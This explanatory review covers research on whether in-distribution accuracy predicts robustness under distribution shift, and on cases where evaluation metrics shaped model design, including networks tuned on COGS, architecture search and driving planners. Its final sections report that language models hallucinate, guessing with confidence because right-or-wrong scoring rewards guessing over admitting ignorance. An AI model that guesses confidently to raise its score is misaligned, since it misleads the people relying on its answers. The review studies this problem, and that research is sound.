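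Most methods designed to improve robustness have done little to improve it on natural shifts. Miller and colleagues cite earlier tests in which adversarial training, data augmentation and several other methods failed to beat ordinary training on new ImageNet pictures, objects in unusual settings and satellite images. Pretraining on more varied data sometimes helps. On the wildlife pictures, it put models on a different line, perhaps because ImageNet shows animals from more angles than the wildlife cameras do.

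Effective robustness is a poor metric for choosing a model. On a yes-or-no task where the line has a slope of 0.7 and no offset, a model that gets 97.7% on ID data and 91.9% on shifted data would fall to 73.9% and 71.0% if coin tosses replaced half its answers. The line predicts only 67.3% on shifted data for a model with 73.9% ID accuracy, so the coin tosses add 3.7 points of effective robustness while making the model much worse on both tests.

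When choosing a model, OOD accuracy itself matters. If the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy holds for the distribution shifts that occur in use, the candidate with the highest ID accuracy will also have the highest OOD accuracy, so ID accuracy is enough to choose between models. Miller and colleagues state this as a conditional and say that more research is needed on when the trend holds.

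### Underspecification

The Camelyon17 models with equal ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy are an example of underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many models that perform equally well on ID data but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this can happen even when developers change only the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting values and other chance elements of training.

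They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with the same data and settings. They then tested the copies on the usual ImageNet pictures, altered versions of those pictures, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Average of 50 copies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
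| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies should differ by about half a point on ordinary pictures and by about 11 points on pixelated ones. A developer could not have used accuracy on ordinary pictures to predict which copies would do well on pixelated ones, because the correlations between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the altered pictures were too weak to distinguish from zero.

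The copies' scores on the ordinary pictures varied no more than they would if errors fell at random among the copies. Their ObjectNet scores varied more than that, so some copies really were better than others on ObjectNet. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a system meant for clinics. They made ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from pictures of the retina, again varying only the random seed. The versions performed similarly on pictures from the types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on pictures from a new type. Only 287 pictures came from the new type, but sampling error alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

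These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images. The copies averaged 86.2% on ImageNet, 55.5% on the pixelated pictures and 52.0% on ObjectNet. The more accurate design was far more robust, though its extra training data may explain much of the difference. Among copies of the same design, accuracy was little help in choosing which one to use.

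A line can therefore fit thousands of models well and still be of little use for choosing between two models with similar ID accuracy. Suppose each extra point of ID accuracy goes with one extra point of OOD accuracy, and models scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that leads its rival by 5 points on ID data will almost certainly lead on shifted data too. A model that leads by 0.35 points, as model A did in the first worked example, will lead on shifted data only about 60% of the time.

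D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers could often get the behaviour they want without losing in-distribution accuracy, because a sound model may be among the equally accurate ones.

### Misspecification

In other cases, a robust model cannot have the highest in-distribution accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, in which case the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it. In practice, doctors would use the model before anyone had drawn on the patient's skin. Retraining with another random seed would not help, because every accurate copy would also rely on the ink.

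Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, call this misspecification, and explain it with a small linear model. It has two kinds of feature:

y = γ·x_inv + noise

x_spu = y + α × noise

Invariant features predict the answer equally well on in-distribution (ID) and shifted data. Each shortcut feature is a noisy copy of the answer, and the amount of noise differs between ID and shifted data. Teney and colleagues prove that if the amount of noise changes enough, giving the model one more shortcut feature lowers its average squared error on ID data and raises it on shifted data.

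Numbers show what "enough" means. Say the invariant feature alone predicts y with a loss of 1 on any data. In the training data, the shortcut's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear predictor then gives the shortcut a weight of 0.8 and the invariant feature 0.2, which cuts the ID loss from 1 to 0.2. If the shortcut's noise has a standard deviation of s on shifted data, the same predictor has a loss there of

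0.04 + 0.64s²

When s is 1, the shortcut is twice as noisy and the loss is 0.68, but the model that uses the shortcut is still better on both kinds of data. When s is 2, the loss is 2.6, and the model without the shortcut is much better. The two models perform equally well on the shifted data when s is about 1.22. Results from the same two models can therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on the size of the shift. More training data of the same kind would make no difference, since the calculation already assumes a perfect fit to the ID data.

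In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the answer, can also be enough to make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. Shortcuts can contribute because they tend to overshadow the more complex features that a model should use.

### Inverse patterns in real data

To look for misspecification in real data, Teney and colleagues returned to Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from hospitals that stain and photograph tissue differently. The task is to detect whether an image patch contains a tumour. The researchers took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 models. In nearly every group of models that shared a network, those with higher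 ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, although the ID differences were small.

They then trained a more varied set, 24 final layers at a time, with a penalty whenever two layers were sensitive to the same features. These 24,000 models covered a much wider range of accuracies. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell. Few developers would train models this way, so the varied set mainly shows what is possible. The 1,000 ordinary models are closer to what a developer would choose from, and among them the trade-off appeared just from varying the length of training.

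Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets, which they had picked without knowing what to expect. They used standard training methods and recorded results after every pass through the data. The four were not equally clear:

- In a set of research abstracts, where the OOD examples came from a different period, the models with the best ID and OOD accuracy were clearly different ones.
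- Waterbirds gave a similar result, but its shortcut is artificial, and the researchers measured OOD performance by the worst group.
- In CivilComments, the trade-off was pronounced when they trained the whole network and minimal when they trained only the last layer.
- In a set of yearbook portraits from different decades, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

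In the fifth dataset, hospital records used to predict readmission, the best models were nearly the same by either measure. The yearbook result may matter more than its size suggests, because developers choose only among the most accurate models.

### Did earlier studies look in the wrong place?

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse patterns because of how they selected their models. A large 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues found several relationships between ID and OOD accuracy, but never an inverse one. It relied on different architectures for variety, and these often learn much the same features. To show how a narrow sample can hide inverse trends, Teney and colleagues took their own ordinary Camelyon17 models, kept only those trained for ten passes, and plotted all ten networks together. The inverse trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with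 similar ID accuracy and varied OOD accuracy, like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

Two studies selected models for high in-distribution (ID) accuracy, so neither could have found a model that gave up some ID accuracy for robustness. Angarano and colleagues compared the robustness of image classifiers but kept only the versions with the highest ID accuracy. Lynch and colleagues tuned their models for ID accuracy, which came out at 98–99% for every method, and then reported no correlation with out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Teney and colleagues point out that researchers can't test whether ID and OOD accuracy are positively correlated if they assume so and discard models with lower ID accuracy.

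The criticism applies less to Miller and colleagues, who included models with a wide range of accuracies and, in some experiments, tested networks after every pass through the data. But with such a wide range, R² can be close to 1 even if the trend bends downwards for the few most accurate models, because there are hundreds of weaker ones. Teney and colleagues quote Miller and colleagues as suggesting that developers could "focus on a single metric", and call this ill-advised when the metric cannot capture a trade-off. They acknowledge that they don't know how common such trade-offs are.

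### Subsets that reverse the trend

A positive trend over a whole dataset can also conceal a negative one in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, devised a method called OODSelect to find such parts:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data.
2. Record each model's ID accuracy, and whether it gets each OOD example right.
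3. Search for the S examples on which ID and OOD accuracy have the lowest correlation across models.
4. Measure the correlation on those examples again, using models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The method instead gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

correlation + λ × (S − total weight)²

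where the second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The search uses 60% of the models, the researchers choose among its results with another 20%, and the last 20% provide the final figures.

The largest reversal came from chest X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of X-rays to detect whether a scan showed anything abnormal, and tested them on 71,433 scans from a fifth collection. Across the models, the correlation between transformed ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 scans (77% of the total), it was −0.60. That figure is somewhat uncertain, since their more detailed results give −0.46 for a subset of the same size and −0.83 for a subset of 50,000.

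Three quarters of the scans can go against the trend for the full set because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not by how much. A strongly negative correlation on a subset can therefore reflect only a small loss in accuracy. Suppose each extra point of ID accuracy lowers accuracy on the 77% by 0.1 points and raises it on the other 23% by 2 points. Accuracy on the full set then rises by about 0.4 points.

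The subset seems to be medically meaningful. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest area. A hospital with many such patients could get worse results by choosing the model with the highest overall accuracy.

The size of the reversal varied greatly between datasets. The table gives the largest subset on which the ordinary correlation was −0.3 or lower. The last column gives that subset's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models.

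| Dataset | Correlation, all OOD examples | Largest reversed subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.86 | 77% | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 0.89 | 25% | −0.54 |
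| PACS (photographs and drawings) | 0.81 | 6% | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, which is true for most of the datasets. But the rank correlation is positive for PACS and for one of the two Camelyon17 hospitals, so a few unusual models may have caused the reversal in those two cases. Rank matters most for model selection, because a developer wants to know which model comes first.

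### Is the reversal real?

One objection is that anyone can reverse a correlation by picking the right examples. A model that beats another overall usually still loses on some examples, and a subset made up of those will favour the weaker model. Salaudeen and colleagues address this objection with several controls.

Random subsets of the X-rays kept the strong positive correlation, 0.84 at 55,000 scans, so subset size does not explain the negative correlation in OODSelect's subsets. A second comparison used the scans that models most often got wrong, to test whether OODSelect had simply found the hard cases. Small subsets of these scans gave a correlation near zero, and the lowest at any size was −0.44. At 35,000 scans, the correlation was 0.45 for the hardest cases and −0.95 for OODSelect.

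The researchers used held-out models to test whether the search results depended only on quirks of the models used in the search. The held-out models could still be similar to those models, so the researchers also used separate families, for example by searching with one type of network and testing on another. The reversal became weaker but did not disappear.

The controls are good evidence that OODSelect found a stable property of the data, but they are less conclusive about its cause. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because a better model would disagree with them more often and so lose accuracy on those scans. The control with the hardest scans does not rule this out, because nearly every model fails on them, which leaves almost no variation to correlate with anything. The five X-ray collections also followed different labelling guidelines, so a model that had learned the guidelines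 of the first four especially well might lose accuracy on the fifth. A shortcut is a plausible explanation, but checking the labels of the selected scans would be a more direct test.

Even if shortcuts are the cause, the positive correlation for the full set is still real. A developer who expects to use a model on the same mixture of patients should still prefer one with high ID accuracy. The reversal matters to a developer who expects a different mixture, or who cares how well the model performs on each kind of patient.

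### Language models

The question is harder to ask about language models, because their training data covers so much of the internet that it is often unclear what counts as out of distribution. Salaudeen and colleagues met the same problem with models that link images and text. When these models classified pictures without further training, their accuracy on the ID examples correlated with their accuracy on the reversed subsets at between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because the models had not trained specifically on either set. Both sets may have been equally unfamiliar, or both may have been somewhere in the training data.

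In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim that performance and robustness go together. They gave nine open language models 100 questions from each of six datasets, and asked each question in 24 ways, for example by rewording it or adding random characters. They counted a model as robust on a question if all 24 answers agreed. Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure.

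Much of the fit comes from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. Each data point is one model on one dataset, and every model scored 95–97% on a set of film reviews but much lower on graduate-level science. Models with similar scores on the same dataset could differ considerably in consistency. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss were one point apart in performance, but the larger gave consistent answers to 78% of the questions and the smaller to 56%. Consistency is also a narrow kind of robustness. A model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times counts as robust, and a model that relies on a shortcut can too, because rewording a question does not change what the shortcut predicts.

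Larger changes to the data give mixed results. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for related tasks. OPT 30B scored higher than OLMo2 7B on in-distribution data (96.1% to 90.6%) and on MNLI, a similar dataset (86.0% to 70.7%). But on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, OPT was at chance with 49.7%, while OLMo2 scored 64.6%.

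The study also removed the part of each out-of-distribution score that in-distribution accuracy could predict, then measured whether the remainders on different tests were correlated during training. The correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, with no consistent pattern across models. A language model that is more robust than its accuracy predicts on one shifted test may therefore be less robust than predicted on another.

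*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages so that the researchers could measure how far each test was from the training data and rule out contamination. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights, taught models the original language better than putting examples in the prompt. On five other languages at increasing distances from the original, the two methods did about equally well, and both did well only on the nearest. Fine-tuning's higher in-distribution accuracy neither improved nor reduced robustness.

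A survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), describes results from BOSS, a benchmark of language tasks whose test data differ from the training data. The relationship between accuracy and robustness was a straight line in some cases and bent or V-shaped in others. *ThinkBench* (2025) found that larger models scored higher on reasoning questions and lost less accuracy when researchers rewrote the questions. But its measure of robustness partly reflects contamination. Rewriting questions lowered scores much less for a 2024 mathematics contest than for older contests, which suggests that models had seen the older originals.

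A language model's training data may matter more than its design. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another. The training data determined this relationship, while model size, training settings and even large differences in architecture had little effect. If the same is true of accuracy, developers can safely compare architectures by in-distribution score when all of them have trained on the same data. The score is less reliable for comparing models from different companies, which have trained on different data.

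### Which shifts favour which side

Teney and colleagues describe how the relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy depends on the size of the shift. With a small shift, ID and OOD accuracy rise together. With a larger shift, more features become misleading, so models with the same ID accuracy may differ widely on OOD data, or the models with the highest ID accuracy may do worse on it. With an extreme shift, all models do similarly badly on OOD data.

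Making the test pictures less like the training pictures is not enough to reverse the trend, however. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the OOD pictures least similar to the training pictures, as measured by another image model. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy usually stayed positive, and was sometimes stronger than for randomly selected pictures. An unfamiliar picture can be hard for every model without giving the weaker ones an advantage. The trend reverses only if features that helped the more accurate models on ID data lead them to wrong predictions on the new data.

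Accuracy is a good guide to robustness when a shift makes the task harder but the same features remain useful, as with new photographs from similar sources or later satellite images. It is a poor guide when the shift changes what a shortcut predicts, as when birds appear against the opposite background or a new hospital stains its slides differently. Developers often can't tell in advance which kind of shift they face. Ten copies of a network trained from different random seeds may all score 95% on the old hospital's slides, and developers would have to test them on another hospital's slides to find out which still work.

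## Designs that won because of the metric

To show that a metric caused a design choice, researchers have to change how people or programs use the metric, keep everything else the same, and see whether a different design wins. They have rarely done this for designs that people went on to use. More often they show that a metric failed to reveal a weakness, in which case people may have chosen the design because of habit, cost or luck.

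The evidence that metrics determined design varies in strength across four well-studied cases: networks that have to recombine rules, image classifiers designed by software, driving planners, and language models. In the first two, the score clearly determined the choice, because a program applied it automatically. In the other two, the metric rewarded a weakness, but it is harder to show that developers accepted that weakness to get a better score. Memorising individual training examples plays no clear part in any of the four. The metrics failed to measure other things, such as whether a model relied on a shortcut or abstained when it did not know the answer.

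### Stopping too early on COGS

Someone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can follow the instruction "jump twice" without having heard it before. To test whether neural networks can do the same, researchers use datasets whose out-of-distribution (OOD) test examples are longer than the training examples or combine familiar parts in new ways. Two of these datasets are SCAN, in which the network turns commands into sequences of actions, and COGS, in which it turns English sentences into logical formulas.

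Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, tested transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on five such datasets. The COGS paper had reported an OOD accuracy of 35% with early stopping, which checked the network on in-distribution (ID) validation data every 500 training steps and ended training after five checks without improvement. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 65%. It reached 81% after they also changed the learning rate and the scaling of the numbers that represent words and positions, and removed a technique that discourages overconfidence.

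When early stopping ended training, the network was already close to perfect on ID data, so the validation set could no longer measure improvement. The network's OOD accuracy was still rising, and in some runs it was less than half of what it would have reached with more training.

This is good evidence that the validation score caused the choice, because only the stopping rule changed between the 35% and 65% results. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because the original set-up was so unstable that a different random seed cut its accuracy to 2.5%. COGS also has no OOD validation set, so Csordás and colleagues had to study their changes on the OOD test itself. This may have led to overfitting that made the 81% slightly too high. The 65% came from a single change, which left little room for such overfitting. These results don't show whether the early networks had memorised their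 examples or had just not finished learning the rules.

OOD validation data would not have been enough if developers had chosen models by the wrong metric. COGS selected models by loss, which depends on the probability p that the network gives to the right output and is commonly calculated as −ln p. Csordás and colleagues found that OOD loss and OOD accuracy could both rise during training, because the network became more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose a network gets half its answers right, and gives the right output a probability of 0.8 in those cases and 0.1 in the others. Its average loss is 1.26. If it later gets 60% right, and those probabilities change to 0.99 and 0.01, its average loss rises to 1.85. A developer choosing by loss would keep the earlier, less accurate network.

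### Position encodings that looked equally good

A transformer must represent the order of words. An absolute position encoding marks each word as first, second or third, while a relative encoding marks how far apart two words are. Csordás and colleagues compared the two in standard transformers and in universal transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly instead of learning separate layers. The table shows out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy in per cent. They left out one result because training was unstable.

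| OOD test | Standard, absolute | Standard, relative | Universal, absolute | Universal, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 30 | 72 | 21 | 100 |
| PCFG (list operations), longer sequences | 65 | – | 78 | 85 |
| PCFG, new combinations | 87 | 89 | 93 | 96 |
| COGS | 80 | 81 | 78 | 77 |

All these designs scored 100% or close to it on in-distribution data. A developer choosing by that score would have had no reason to prefer the universal transformer with relative positions, even though it got every long SCAN command right and the standard design with absolute positions got 30% of them right.

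Much of the difference on SCAN comes from deciding when to stop. With absolute positions, a network can learn to end its output at the positions where training outputs ended. This shortcut works on new commands of the usual length but fails on longer ones. An earlier study cited by Csordás and colleagues tested networks trained on outputs of up to 26 symbols. The networks got none of the longer outputs right, but 76% when the researchers told them how long the output should be.

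Researchers had mostly copied their settings, including absolute positions, from machine translation, where those settings worked well. The metric's only role here was failing to prevent a poor choice. Position encodings also mattered little on COGS, where they made a difference of about one point, so they explain almost none of the improvement from 35% to 81%.

Another group published similar gains from relative positions and universal transformers in the same year. Csordás and colleagues asked designers of future datasets to provide out-of-distribution (OOD) validation data as well as an OOD test, and to make the test hard enough that a model could not pass it just by being tuned on the validation data.

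### Architectures that learn quickly

In neural architecture search, a program designs the network, usually by designing one small block, called a cell, and stacking copies of it. A cell contains several nodes, and the program chooses how to connect them and what operation each connection performs.

The search has to score many candidates, and training each one fully would take too much computation. A search called AmoebaNet trained each candidate for only a few passes through the data. Others, such as DARTS, adjusted the design and the network's weights at the same time, so no candidate received much training. A cell that learned quickly therefore had an advantage over one that learned slowly but would have ended up more accurate.

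In *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) examined the cells produced by five popular searches. Nearly all were close to the widest and shallowest cells the search allowed, with most nodes connected directly to the cell's inputs and few connected to each other. When the researchers rewired the cells at random and trained them, the original cells learned faster and more steadily than the deeper, narrower rewired versions. Replacing the operations while keeping the wiring made almost no difference to the speed, so the wiring seems to explain why the original cells learned faster.

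They also offer a mathematical reason. In a deep cell, information passes through the layers in sequence, and each layer can amplify the effect of a change in the weights. For a simplified cell without non-linear operations, they prove that the bound on how sharply the gradient can change is multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of every earlier layer. If three earlier layers each have a largest eigenvalue of 1.5, the bound is 1.5³, or about 3.4 times as high as in a cell whose layers sit side by side. Training has to take smaller steps when the gradient changes more sharply. This is an upper bound, so it does not show that real deep cells are always that much harder to train.

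Faster learning did not reliably lead to better networks. Shu and colleagues fully trained each popular cell and 13 randomly rewired versions of it on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark. The popular cells beat most of their rivals, but for every search except AmoebaNet, at least one random version was more accurate. The researchers also made the popular cells as wide and shallow as possible. The table shows the resulting change in test error in percentage points, where a positive number means a worse network.

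| Search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | +0.15 | −0.20 | +0.17 |
| AmoebaNet | +0.15 | −0.27 | +0.94 |
| ENAS | +0.12 | −0.63 | +0.68 |
| DARTS | +0.06 | −0.26 | +0.75 |
| SNAS | −0.19 | −0.58 | +0.21 |

The changes on CIFAR-10 are too small to mean much, since a single result has a standard error of about 0.16 points. On the other two datasets the changes are more consistent but go in opposite directions. The widest, shallowest cells were therefore not generally better or worse.

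The score certainly determined which designs won these searches, because the program keeps whatever scores highest. It very plausibly favoured wide cells because they learn quickly, but Shu and colleagues did not rerun a search with fully trained candidates to see whether deeper cells would win. The harm also seems to have been small. The metric rewarded fast learning where researchers wanted final accuracy, and neither memorisation nor a shortcut was involved.

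Shu and colleagues recommended scoring candidates in a way that better predicts their final accuracy. They also cite two 2019 studies in which picking architectures at random worked as well as several of the searches, or better. Karpathy left an AI agent to tune a language model with a time limit on each experiment, which should also favour changes that speed up early learning, though in that case faster training was the aim.

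### Driving without looking

A driving planner plans a car's path over the next few seconds. Testing one on the road is slow and dangerous, so researchers often use recordings of human drivers. They give the planner a recorded moment and measure how far its path is from the one the human took. They also count how often the planned path would hit a recorded vehicle or pedestrian. Researchers call this open-loop testing because the planner's output never affects its next input.

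The usual dataset was nuScenes, about 1,000 scenes recorded mostly in Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave a small network no images, only 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and whether it should turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's planned paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. Its paths led to collisions slightly more often, in 0.19% of cases against 0.14%, a difference of only two or three cases out of 4,819.

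The turning command helped the network somewhat, because it came from what the human driver did over the next three seconds. Without the command, the network's error was 0.35 metres, still lower than VAD's. Zhai and colleagues call their network "an impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, went further and removed the recent path, since a human had produced it. They also added a metric, the share of planned paths that crossed the edge of the road. The table shows averages over the next one, two and three seconds. VAD and UniAD, another leading planner, use cameras and also receive the car's speed and other data about its motion.

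| Planner | Distance from human's path | Collisions | Road edge crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

The network without cameras ranks first by distance and UniAD third, but UniAD leaves the road least often by a clear margin. The old metrics did not show this because the car was driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, and when a car is driving straight, its current speed and direction predict most of what a human will do next.

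The car's speed is a useful input for a planner, but the planner can rely on it as a shortcut instead of using the camera images. Li and colleagues tested this by giving VAD blank images. Its distance error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, whereas giving it half the car's true speed raised the error to 3.19 metres. They conclude that losing the images left planning largely unaffected. The distance error supports this, but blank images also raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54% and the share of paths crossing the road edge from 2.47% to 3.71%, so the cameras were contributing to VAD's planning in ways that the distance metric barely reflected.

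Developers who relied on the metrics could also reject a useful component. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to recognise the road layout as well. Its distance error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%, so a developer using these two standard metrics would have dropped the new component. But the planner now crossed the road edge in 2.60% of cases instead of 4.26%, and its collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%.

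Turns made up only about 13% of the test. When the car was driving straight, the extra component raised the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.91%, which outweighed its benefit on turns in the average. If r is the share of turns, the collision rate in per cent is 0.40 + 1.85r without the component and 0.91 − 0.13r with it. The two rates are equal when r is about 26%, so the two designs would have scored about the same on a test with twice as many turns.

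UniAD is the clearest example of a design aimed at one of these metrics. Its final step adjusted the planned path to avoid other road users. This step reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the share of paths crossing the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. For every collision it prevented, about 55 more paths crossed the edge. UniAD's designers may have wanted to prevent collisions regardless of the metric, but the standard metrics would not have shown them the increase in road-edge crossings.

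The evidence that the metric caused the broader reliance on speed is weaker. Adding the car's motion to UniAD's planning cut its distance error from 1.03 to 0.46 metres, so a developer choosing by distance would add it, but a careful engineer might add it anyway. The metric's flaw was that it could not distinguish a planner that used speed alongside its cameras from one that mostly ignored the cameras.

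The road-edge metric is also flawed. Some of the marked edges are safe to cross, and human drivers cross them. When Li and colleagues gave VAD input indicating that the car was stationary, the planner produced very short paths, which crossed the edge in only 1.23% of cases, half the normal rate.

A closed-loop test avoids some of these problems by letting the planner drive in a simulator, where its mistakes affect where the car goes next. A planner that steers one degree off course at 10 metres a second is about half a metre from the human's path after three seconds. That is a respectable open-loop result, and the next open-loop example starts with the car back in the right place. In a closed loop, a planner that never corrects the error will be 3.5 metres off after 20 seconds and probably in another lane.

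In 2023, Li and colleagues still saw good reasons to use recordings, because simulated camera images and simulated drivers' reactions are not very realistic. Researchers have since used both recordings and simulators. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports the road-edge metric on nuScenes alongside closed-loop tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. The CARLA tests measure how much of a route the planner completes and how well it drives. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends using open-loop scores only as supplementary evidence. It cites a study which found that the standard open-loop tests can hide failures that appear when the planner is in control.

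### Language models that guess

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that scoring by accuracy encourages this because "I don't know" gets the same score as a wrong answer. Guessing someone's birthday therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, since the guess will be right about once in 365 tries. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

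Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. At t = 0.5 the cost is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. Setting t to zero gives ordinary accuracy, under which any guess is worth making.

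*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

In the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy would lead a developer to reject a fix for hallucination. With the fix, a model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. They tried it on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four leading models of the time. The table gives percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores for accuracy and for right answers minus wrong ones.

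| Model | Right, no fix | Right, with fix | Wrong, no fix | Wrong, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The fix cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by one third for Claude. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected it. Gemini's accuracy fell by 10 points and its error rate by 19, so the fix raises its score if the metric deducts more than about half a point for each wrong answer. A smaller penalty is enough for the other three.

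This shows that the metric rewards guessing, but not that any developer has rejected such a fix because of it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA. Asking every question twice also costs more, which could deter developers under any metric.

Grading is also not the only possible cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues trace it first to the stage when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of birthdays appear just once in that text, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. These are one-off facts like the rare examples in Feldman's argument, and a model that had memorised them all would have less need to guess. Right-or-wrong grading later gives developers little reason to stop the model from guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations proposed by researchers.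 One is a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. The other is that models are trained on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

The case for a causal effect is stronger when developers use a benchmark's grading to train a model as well as to choose one, a distinction drawn in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026). One common training method has the model answer a question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose eight attempts at a hard question produce one lucky guess, six wrong guesses and one admission of ignorance. The lucky guess earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so training reinforces the lucky guess and discourages the admission of ignorance exactly as much as the wrong guesses. Rewarding abstention seems to have the opposite effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning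 When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining during training could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, because otherwise developers would have to guess how cautious their models should be. The four models in the Nature experiment abstained more when the threshold was higher, but they were still overconfident. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

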